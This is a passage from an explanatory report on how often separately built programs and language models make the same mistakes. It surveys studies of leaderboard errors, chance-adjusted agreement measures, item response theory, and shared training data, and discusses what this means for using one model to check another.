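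Using two methods can help even when they share many hard inputs. A mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. This is because (θA − θB)² is never negative, so θAθB is at most the average of θA² and θB². But if A is much more reliable than B, two A versions may still be the better choice.

The value of forced diversity also depends on the voting rule, and under majority voting it can increase failures. Suppose 100 inputs are equally likely. Method A always fails on inputs 1 and 2, method B on inputs 2 and 3, and method C on inputs 1 and 3. Each method fails on 2% of inputs, but a majority of the three fails on 3%, because two methods are wrong on each of the three inputs. If the inputs are false claims and the rule requires unanimous approval, the same three methods let none through, because at least one method rejects each claim.

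A manager rarely knows in advance which inputs will be hard for each method. When Littlewood and Miller applied their model to Knight and Leveson's data, the covariance was positive. They found a negative covariance in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because the necessary restrictions would have stopped software and system engineers from talking to each other, and those conversations help catch mistakes in the requirements.

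### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

Language models have made extra versions easier to produce. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents, which combine a language model with tools for writing and running code. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked each for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests.

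On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times. About 115 such cases would be expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Even when two failing versions came from different tools, they often failed on exactly the same inputs (87 of 158 pairs).

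Majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. Voting eliminated the worst case, a version that failed 10,469 times. However, the groups of three that failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs and a maximum of 419, which suggests that the vote removed isolated mistakes and left a shared one. More than half of the single versions never failed, including every version from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screen. The experiment covered only one program, with one attempt for each combination of tool, model and language.

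*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, published in July 2026 by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, covered far more problems. The researchers had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The prompts made a plain request, asked for step-by-step reasoning or asked for an unconventional solution. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2 but not the largest frontier systems, and some came from the same developer. The researchers discarded any solution that failed any of three basic tests.

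Different models wrote noticeably different code. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of C++ solutions averaged 0.76 when they came from the same model and 0.55 when they came from different models. Changing the prompt had almost no effect. But much of the variety was superficial, and the solutions still tended to fail the same tests.

To measure this, Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that two solutions both failed and compared that count with the number expected by chance, given how many tests each failed. The difference averaged 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. For example, if two solutions each fail three of ten tests, chance alone gives an average of 0.9 shared failures, and a difference of 2.04 standard deviations means about 2.3. The calculation treats all tests within each group as equally hard, so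 some of the excess may come from the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Comparisons of language models can adjust for differences in difficulty.

Even solutions that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault. The researchers inspected about 650 partly correct solutions to fifteen problems. In one problem, which depended on how values were arranged on a grid, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignored the arrangement.

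Majority voting slightly raised the share of problems solved without failing any test, from 88% for a single solution to 90% with three and 91% with five. This was 43–44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. Using different models did help, since groups drawn from a single model achieved only 27% of the possible gain with three solutions and 24% with five. The two models whose failures overlapped least, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three solutions and 69% with five. The most reliable combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini (also from OpenAI), solved 97% of problems, slightly fewer than the 98% that GPT-OSS solved alone.

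## How often do models from different developers make the same mistake?

Language models offer far more evidence about shared errors than the software experiments did, because public leaderboards publish hundreds of models' answers to the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random.

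### Matching wrong answers on two leaderboards

The 60% comes from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard on which 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each question has four options, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. The other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Models choosing wrong answers at random there would match 12.7% of the time, but the actual models matched 42.3% of the time on average. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

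Some models from different developers made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the developer Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. An institution that used one model to check the other would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

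The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they agree on a wrong answer overall. For checkers that can only accept or reject a claim, the figure would always be 100%, because two checkers that are both wrong about a claim must have given the same verdict. The figure matters more to someone who compares two models' answers to a question. When both are wrong, the comparison reveals a problem only if the answers differ, which happened 40% of the time on HELM.

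Kim and colleagues also tested judgement by having 20 models from five developers rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. They then used regression to estimate how the overlap between two models' errors varied with the features of the pair.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face: same wrong answer | HELM: same wrong answer | Résumés: error correlation |
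|---|---|---|---|
| Different developers, average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Added if the developer is the same | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 (not clearly above zero) |
| Added if the base architecture is the same | 0.076 | no data | no data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.086 |

Sharing a developer made only a small difference. On HELM, two accurate models from different developers chose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with 62% for two average models from the same developer. On Hugging Face, the two kinds of pair matched about equally often. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two developers therefore gets a pair whose wrong answers match unusually often. The features in the regressions explained between 34% and 61% of the variation among pairs, so developer and accuracy leave much of it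 unexplained.

Shared mistakes distort grading. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and used its answers to grade the other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than the judge.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so model errors may not explain the whole difference. In a second simulation, which matched applicants to jobs, employers hired best when they used the latest model from each developer.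 Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their higher accuracy outweighed this.

### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. If two models make errors independently and each is right 90% of the time, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. If each is right half the time, the figure is 50%. A measure of similarity must subtract this expected agreement to compare pairs with different accuracies.

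Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means that two models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means that they always agree. For questions with k options, the expected agreement is

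a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option.

For example, if two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If both are right on 70% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 6%, their observed agreement is 76% and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31.

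CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas an older measure counted two models as alike whenever both were wrong. CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to the options instead of their final choices. If one model gives an option 51% and another gives it 49%, they then count as nearly alike, although their final choices may differ.

Goel and colleagues used the measure to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine open-weight judges marked 39 models' written answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic subjects, as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose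 because accurate models tend both to resemble a good judge and to deserve high marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). The judge and the model it favored were from the same family in this example, but judges also favored similar models from other developers. A rule that only stops a model from judging its own developer's work would therefore remove self-preference but not this wider bias.

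Differences between models also help in training. In *weak-to-strong* training, researchers train a stronger model (the student) on answers supplied by a weaker one (the supervisor). Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues found that this training raised the students' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%.

Students gained more from the supervisor's training on tasks where the two models' answers had differed more at the start. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy. Goel and colleagues then looked at questions that the supervisor got right but the student got wrong even after training on the true answers. When trained by the supervisor instead, the student answered 42% of these correctly, which suggests that it had picked up knowledge it lacked from the supervisor. A second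 checker is useful for much the same reason, because it can have knowledge that the first lacks.

To see how similarity changes as models improve, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on two tests. This agrees with the result from Kim and colleagues, but the two studies used some of the same leaderboard data, so they are not fully independent.

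### Newer models

The models in those two studies are now old, and many were small. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, December 2025) compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each from a different developer, on 1,125 questions taken from real research tasks. The models did well and badly at the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' task scores was above 0.8. GPT-5, for instance, scored 0.85 at planning how to synthesise a molecule but 0.23 at working out a molecule's structure from a magnetic resonance spectrum.

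Scores by task show which kinds of work all four models do poorly, but not whether they give the same wrong answers. Song and colleagues have less evidence on that, but they found that all four models made the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. They conclude that a majority vote among models from different developers may add little on the hardest questions.

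The figures are higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made almost no difference. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other forecasts.

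Hossain and colleagues tested six models from 2026: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models. Each model picked the better of two responses to a prompt. Over 400 such comparisons, the errors of pairs of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so using another developer's model brought no visible benefit. The errors of GPT, Claude and Grok were the most alike, with an average correlation of 0.56.

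Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one reduced the correlation between their errors to 0.07. The open-weight models were wrong on about a third of the comparisons, and such different error rates limit the correlation to about 0.5 at most, but 0.07 is small even relative to that limit. This suggests that a difference in ability reduces the correlation more than a difference in developer does, though it also means that one of the two models is much less accurate.

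*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a model from TypeSafe, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Jev writes no text and only returns a probability for each permitted answer. All four models marked the same work against rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as grammar or relevance. The 5,003 judgements came from seven public datasets with human ratings.

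Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of work, 84 in all, and checked whether the three language models made the same ones. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, even though Jev doesn't reason in words before it answers and so might be expected to make different mistakes. They estimated that 50.3% would match by chance, based on how often each language model gave that same wrong rating to other work with the same criterion and human rating. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated 94.8% of the errors.

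Perplexity's Decider, a second model of this type, gave a similar but weaker result, with 86.5% of errors repeated against 47.9% expected by chance. But on one set of essays, the language models repeated its confident errors no more often than chance predicted.

This overlap limited the benefit of combining judges. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which Jev judged every case first and passed the ones it was uncertain about to a language model. Such a system can beat the language model only on cases that Jev gets right and the language model gets wrong, and there were few of these. The best version was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even though the researchers already knew the correct answers when they chose its settings.

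Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human ratings. Where several people had rated the work, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, every judge would differ from the ratings in the same way without having misread anything.

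Wrong labels in a test can make judges' errors look strongly correlated when they are actually independent. If two judges each err independently on 5% of yes-or-no items, and 3% of the test's labels are wrong, both judges will usually disagree with the wrong labels. Each will then appear to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of their labels at random barely changed the correlation, but their open-weight judges were right only about 63% of the time. Accurate judges make so few errors that a few wrong labels can account for most of the errors counted against them.

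### The objection from difficulty

Every claim of excess agreement depends on a *null model*, a statistical description of how often the models would agree if they were independent. Kim and colleagues assumed in theirs that all wrong options are equally tempting, but on many questions some are more tempting than others. If three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of wrong answers, two unrelated models that both err will choose the same option 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), which is not far from the 60% on HELM.

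*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by shuffling each model's own wrong answers to estimate how often they would match by chance. But it compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on only 46 science questions, and with 12 shared errors the result was not statistically significant. The models were confident in their shared wrong answers, so filtering out low-confidence answers would not have removed these errors.

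Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Nikhil Garg also co-authored the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly criticising his own earlier method. The null models used by Kim and Goel treat every question as equally hard. If some questions are harder than others, two unconnected AI models will still tend to fail on the same ones, as Eckhardt and Lee proved for separately written programs.

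To adjust for this, Jo and colleagues borrowed *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same table of answers. In its simplest form, the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ, the question's discrimination, is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. With aᵢ = 1, a model of average ability (θ = 0) has an 84% chance of answering an easy question (d = 1) correctly and a 16% chance on a hard one (d = −1). For a stronger model (θ = 1), the chances are 98% and 50%.

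The theory assumes that once these numbers are fixed, the models' answers are independent. To test this, Jo and colleagues subtract each predicted probability from the result, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and check whether the remainders of two models are correlated. When two average models both fail the easy question, each has a remainder of −0.84 and the product is 0.71. When both fail the hard one, the product is only 0.03. Joint failures therefore add almost nothing to the measured correlation when they were already expected from the question's difficulty.

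In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues applied four null models to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Three ignored question difficulty: the two from the earlier studies and a version of item response theory that held difficulty constant. All three showed strong positive correlations among the AI models. The fourth let difficulty vary, which removed most of the excess correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

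Jo and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the models were independent all along, because a flexible enough null model can make any set of models look independent. They prove this as a theorem. The idea behind the proof can be shown with two checkers that are exact copies of each other and fail on 10% of claims. A null model can divide the claims into two types, one that every checker is certain to get right and one that every checker is certain to get wrong. Within each type the results are fixed, so knowing one checker's result adds no information about the other's. This null model fits the data perfectly, yet it treats the two copies as independent.

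Item response theory with a single ability is far less flexible than this. Researchers can extend it by giving each model several abilities, such as arithmetic and reading. Jo and colleagues prove that the leftover correlation vanishes as the null model becomes flexible enough to fit any pattern, and on both leaderboards it shrank towards zero as they added abilities. The data cannot settle which sources of agreement the null model should account for, so an analyst has to decide before looking at the result.

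In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues kept the null model fixed and changed the set of AI models. With only OpenAI's models from HELM, the leftover correlations looked like noise, although models from one developer probably share much of their training and design. As they added models from other developers, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared.

The same effect appeared in simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of the programs used a method called random forests, and 17 used two other methods. The random forests appeared unrelated when compared only with each other, but their similarity showed when the comparison included programs that made different mistakes.

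The reason is that this method counts a question as hard if the models in the sample tend to get it wrong. If they all share a misconception, the question's high fitted difficulty accounts for their shared errors, and no excess correlation remains. In early 2024, a sample consisting only of chatbots that had picked up the claim about bixonimania would have made "Is bixonimania real?" look very hard. A dermatologist who searched for the condition in the medical literature might have found the question easy.

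Jo and colleagues also prove that if a set of abilities and difficulties predicts the answers to within a small error ε of the best fit, its distance from the best-fitting values is at most proportional to ε/√h. Here h measures the variety among the models and questions, and is small when they are all alike. With little variety, very different sets of abilities and difficulties fit the same answers almost equally well, so the models' agreement can be attributed to either difficulty or dependence. They write that measuring monoculture is therefore hard "precisely when monoculture exists."

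Jo and colleagues cannot tell whether the models on HELM are independent or too uniform for dependence to show. On Hugging Face, where more kinds of developers contribute, the models fell into two clusters, which matched model families and common contributors rather than subjects or overall accuracy. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence that some monoculture remains on that leaderboard after the adjustment for difficulty.

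### Shared failures on easy questions

In some of the recent evidence, models' errors remain correlated after an adjustment for difficulty. Hossain and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each comparison from how the open-weight judges did, then recalculated the correlations among the leading models' errors. The average barely changed on one dataset, from 0.465 to 0.467, and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Using a separate group of models to estimate difficulty prevents errors that only the leading models share from being counted as difficulty. But on the first dataset, the open-weight models' errors had almost no correlation with those of the leading models, so they may have been a poor guide to what the leading models find hard, and adjusting for them could hardly have reduced the average much.

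Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, accounted for question difficulty in their null model. They tested 18 models from six families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. For each pair of models, they measured a question's difficulty as the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong, so that the pair's own mistakes didn't count toward difficulty. They then estimated how likely each model was to fail at each level of difficulty.

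Their first index, the Behavioral Entanglement Index or BEI, measures how often two models fail together beyond what difficulty predicts:

BEI = average over all questions of (1 − d)ʷ × (F₁F₂ − p₁p₂)

F₁ is 1 if the first model fails the question and 0 if not, and p₁ is its predicted chance of failing a question of that difficulty. F₂ and p₂ are the same for the second model. If the models fail independently at a given difficulty, the average is zero apart from chance variation. The factor (1 − d)ʷ gives more weight to easy questions, and w controls how much more.

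Suppose w = 1 and each model in the pair has a 5% chance of failing an easy question that 10% of the other models fail. If both fail it, the question contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.0025), or about 0.90. If both fail a hard question that 80% of the others fail, and each had an 85% chance of failing it, the question contributes 0.2 × (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.06. The joint failure on the easy question counts about 16 times as much, on the reasoning that two capable models should rarely both fail it unless they share a blind spot.

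The second index, Cumulative Information Gain or CIG, asks whether models that fail together also choose the same wrong option. Kuai and colleagues estimate from the other models' errors how tempting each wrong option is. If the options attract shares π₁, π₂ and so on of the wrong answers, two unrelated models that both fail will match with probability c = π₁² + π₂² + …, as in the example of the 70%, 20% and 10% options. The index is

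CIG = (1/T) × sum over questions that both fail of (−log c) × (M − c),

where T is the total number of questions and M is 1 if the two models chose the same wrong option and 0 if not. A match on a popular wrong answer adds little, while a match on one that few other models chose adds a lot. This deals directly with the weakness in the 33% baseline for HELM.

Many of the strongest links were within model families, but several were between models from different developers and remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs tested. By BEI, the second-strongest link was between Meta's Llama-2-70B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B. By CIG, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as close to GPT-4o (0.0525) as GPT-4o was to its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini (0.0523). Among newer models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5 scored 0.0471, slightly higher than the score for a pair of Google's Gemini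 1.5 models (0.0454). There were fewer significant links between open-weight and closed models than between closed models.

The two indices also helped predict which models a judge would overrate. Kuai and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini as judges on a separate set of law and business questions. For each judge, they calculated what share of the answers it marked as correct were correct, both across all models and for each model separately. A lower share for one model than for all models together means that the judge approved too many of that model's wrong answers. The size of this drop had a rank correlation of 0.508 with BEI and 0.520 with CIG. On mathematics problems without multiple-choice options, the correlations were 0.441 and 0.457, even though they had calculated both indices from the biology and psychology questions. Ordinary error correlation predicted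 almost nothing (0.063 on law and business).

This is good evidence that shared blind spots carry over from one subject to another and make one developer's model a worse judge of another's. But the result depends on the extra weight given to easy questions. Without it, the link between BEI and overrating fell to 0.289 on law and business and 0.032 on mathematics, neither statistically significant. On mathematics, w = 1 was the only setting tried that gave a significant result. Repeating the test on new models, with the weight fixed beforehand, would make the finding more secure.

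The argument from Jo and colleagues applies here too. A single number for difficulty leaves out differences between subjects, so two models that are both weaker in biology than in psychology may seem more entangled than they are. The indices can also understate entanglement, because they count any misconception shared by most of the 18 models as difficulty. Wrong answer keys could also create false links. If the key to a question is wrong, the two strongest models may both choose the correct option while weaker models spread across the others. CIG would record their matching answers as a striking coincidence of errors.

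### Dependence and catching errors

Jo and colleagues ask whether models depend on each other, but a newsroom with a second checker needs to know what share of the first checker's errors the second will expose. Gorbett and colleagues call this share *coverage*. It equals 1 − FA/p, where FA is the false-agreement rate and p is the error rate of the better checker.

Difficulty that affects all models alike lowers coverage, even though it does not count as dependence. In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, each checker accepts half of the hard false claims, which make up a tenth of all false claims, and 1% of the rest, or 5.9% overall.

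| Relation between the two checkers | False claims that both accept | Dependence after adjusting for difficulty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, all claims equally hard | 0.35% | none | 94% |
| Unrelated errors, except that some claims are hard for both | 2.5% | none | 57% |
| One checker is a copy of the other | 5.9% | complete | 0% |

In the middle row, an analyst who adjusts for difficulty will correctly report that the checkers are independent, but the newsroom still prints 43% of the false claims that the first checker accepts. A printed false claim is just as bad for readers whether or not it was hard for every model to check. To predict how many errors will get past both checkers, the newsroom should therefore use the rate at which both err on claims like its own, without adjusting for difficulty.

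The adjusted figures are more useful for deciding what to do about the errors. If two models fail together because they share a training source or a method, a third model built differently might catch the error. If they fail together because the evidence is thin or the reasoning is beyond any current model, a third developer's model will probably fail too, and the money would be better spent on a human specialist or on obtaining the original data. Leaderboard answers alone cannot reliably separate these cases, because a misconception common to every model in the sample looks the same as a hard question. Separating them requires outside evidence, such as how human experts do on the same questions or what the models were trained on.

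## Why would separately built models share mistakes?

Models from different developers can learn the same falsehood if their training text includes the same web page. Most developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot measure how much of it overlaps.

### The same pages in different collections

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten large public collections of training data. About half of the distinct documents in RedPajama, an attempt to reproduce the training data of Meta's first Llama model, came from C4, which Google used for its T5 model. About half of the distinct documents in OpenWebText, an imitation of the data behind OpenAI's GPT-2, also appeared in a collection called The Pile. The same encyclopedia of the social sciences was the longest document in both The Pile and RedPajama, so an error in it could reach models from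 several developers.

The makers of RedPajama included C4 deliberately, but teams that work separately also keep many of the same pages. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports that FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, which two teams filtered from the Common Crawl web archive, share 9.19 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Turkish text. The overlap varies widely between collections. In Arabic, CulturaX shares 9.16 billion tokens with C4 but only 0.41 billion with ArabicWeb24.

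*FinGPT* (2023) reports the overlap between two Finnish collections, mC4-Fi and the larger CC-Fi. CC-Fi contains 65% of the web addresses in mC4-Fi, while mC4-Fi contains 29% of those in CC-Fi. A falsehood that appeared on just one page in CC-Fi would probably be missing from mC4-Fi. If ten pages in CC-Fi repeated it, and each had an independent 29% chance of being in mC4-Fi, the chance that at least one was there would be 1 − 0.71¹⁰, or about 97%.

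Nobody outside the companies can make this calculation for the models a newsroom would pair. *Dolma* (2024) names only a handful of models whose developers released the training data, including T5, BLOOM and Pythia, and none is a leading model today. Elazar and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of the data for GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

### Mistakes that spread between sources

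Two models can learn the same mistake even if their training data has no pages in common. Suppose an encyclopedia gives the wrong birth year for a minor composer, and concert programmes and quiz sites copy it. One developer collects the programmes and the other collects the quiz sites. Both models learn the wrong year because it appears most often in their training data. No one seems to have counted how many shared wrong answers arise this way, but bixonimania shows how the copying begins, since a journal article cited the fake preprints.

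Gaps in the data can have the same effect. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a rare kind of case that makes up a share p of all examples. A random sample of n examples contains no such case with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in 1,000 and n is 1,000, the chance that a sample lacks the information is about 37%. If it does, every model that learns from that sample lacks the information too. If three models each learned from a separate sample, the chance that all three lacked it would be 0.37³, or about 5%. Separate samples help only if the sources cover the subject. Cohen and colleagues distinguish these failures from those caused by randomness in training, which repeated training on the same data can reduce.

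### The component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a general version of this idea in *Picking on the Same Person*. Their *component-sharing hypothesis* is that systems with common components, such as training data or an underlying model, will more often fail the same people. They measured shared failure by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people and both fail the same 3%, the ratio is 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.1), or 3.

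To test the effect of data, researchers trained simple programs to predict things such as a person's credit risk or employment. In one version, all the programs learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each learned from different people in the same data set. Error rates were almost identical in the two versions, but programs that shared records failed the same people more often, though there were exceptions. The difference shrank as the samples grew. Language models learn from enormous samples, so training them on different pages from the same web may do little to make their errors differ.

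The tests of shared models gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues trained programs to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Programs trained from scratch failed on the same people most often, although the researchers had expected this of programs built on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. The programs trained from scratch may have learned quirks of the photograph collection that CLIP's broader training kept the others from learning.

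For text, the researchers adapted a language model called RoBERTa to several tasks. Shared failures were most common when they left RoBERTa unchanged and added a simple classifier. Another method changed less than 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters, yet produced about as few shared failures as changing all of them. The number of parameters that models share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together.

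Kim and colleagues describe their 2025 study of leaderboards as partly a large-scale test of the hypothesis. Models with the same developer or base architecture made matching errors more often, which supports it. Accurate models also made matching errors when they shared neither. Those models may have shared undisclosed components, or their errors may have had another cause.

### Raters, suppliers and benchmarks

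Models from different developers can also learn the same mistakes during post-training. A person paid to compare two answers may not have time to check every fact, and may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. If two developers hire the same supplier of raters and give similar instructions, both may reward the same wrong answers. Scale AI, which recruits people to write and rate training examples, has worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta. But the instructions and ratings are mostly private, and there seems to be no public study that traces a shared wrong answer to a common supplier or group of raters.

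The nearest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Similarity rose with accuracy in both groups, but more steeply among the tuned models. Goel and colleagues suggest that the steeper rise came from developers using similar instruction data.

Tuning could also make two models look more alike simply by making both more confident, because the similarity measure, CAPA, takes confidence into account. Suppose two identical models give the correct option a probability of 60% on every four-option question and split the rest equally. Their CAPA is 0. If both instead put all their confidence in the same option on each question and are right 60% of the time, their CAPA is 1.

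Developers also test their models on many of the same benchmarks, and some training collections contain the test questions. Elazar and colleagues found parts of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language tests, in several collections. If an answer key contains an error, models trained on it can learn the same wrong answer, which the benchmark will score as correct. If the leaked key is right, it makes models agree on correct answers instead. Leakage does not seem to explain the correlated forecasting errors described earlier.

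Benchmarks can also produce shared errors even when no test questions leak into the training data. If every developer keeps the version of its model that scores best on the same tests, they will tend to fix the weaknesses those tests detect and leave the others. Knight and Leveson guarded against this by screening each program with a separate set of tests, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with developers of language models.

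### Similar designs

Some mistakes come from the way models process text. In 2024 several chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's. A likely reason is that they received the word as chunks of several letters, which made the individual letters hard to count. Most leading models divide text this way, and most are *transformers*, a design that relates each piece of text directly to the others.

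Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 Mamba, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute, with several transformers, including a Falcon3 model from the same developer and models from Meta and Mistral. Mamba models process text in order and keep a running summary of what came before. To limit the effect of differences in ability, the researchers chose Meta and Mistral models with accuracies within five percentage points of the Mamba model's.

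Among the base models, the two Falcon3 models were the most alike, even though one is a transformer and the other is a Mamba model. Among the instruction-tuned models, the Falcon3 transformer was slightly closer to the other developers' transformers than to Falcon3 Mamba. In both groups, the least similar pairs differed in both developer and design. Goel and colleagues conclude that a new architecture may not be enough to make models' errors differ. The comparison included only one Mamba family, so the effects of design and training data are hard to separate.

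### Do models converge as they improve?

Kim and Goel both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. This could happen even if the models gained no new shared mistakes. Suppose every model gets the same 5% of claims wrong because the sources are wrong, and each model also makes unrelated errors on some of the other claims. Better training removes most of the unrelated errors but not the shared ones, which then make up more of the mistakes that remain.

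| | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that mislead both models | 5% | 5% |
| Unrelated errors on the other claims | 10% | 1% |
| Error rate of each model | 14.5% | 5.95% |
| Both models wrong | 5.95% | 5.01% |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Coverage | 59% | 16% |

The newer pair makes slightly fewer joint errors, but these make up a much larger share of each model's errors. The second checker therefore exposes 16% of the first checker's errors, compared with 59% in the older pair. Knight and Leveson suggested that software testing similarly removed individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

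Difficulty could also explain the trend if stronger models fail only on the hardest questions. Goel and colleagues sorted questions by the share of models that answered them correctly, and found that similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. But this measure also rates a question as hard when models miss it because of a common misconception.

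A more ambitious theory is the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Before producing an answer, a model converts each input into a long list of numbers called a *representation*. According to the hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues reported convergence even between image models and text models. If two models represent the world in the same way, they may also confuse the same things.

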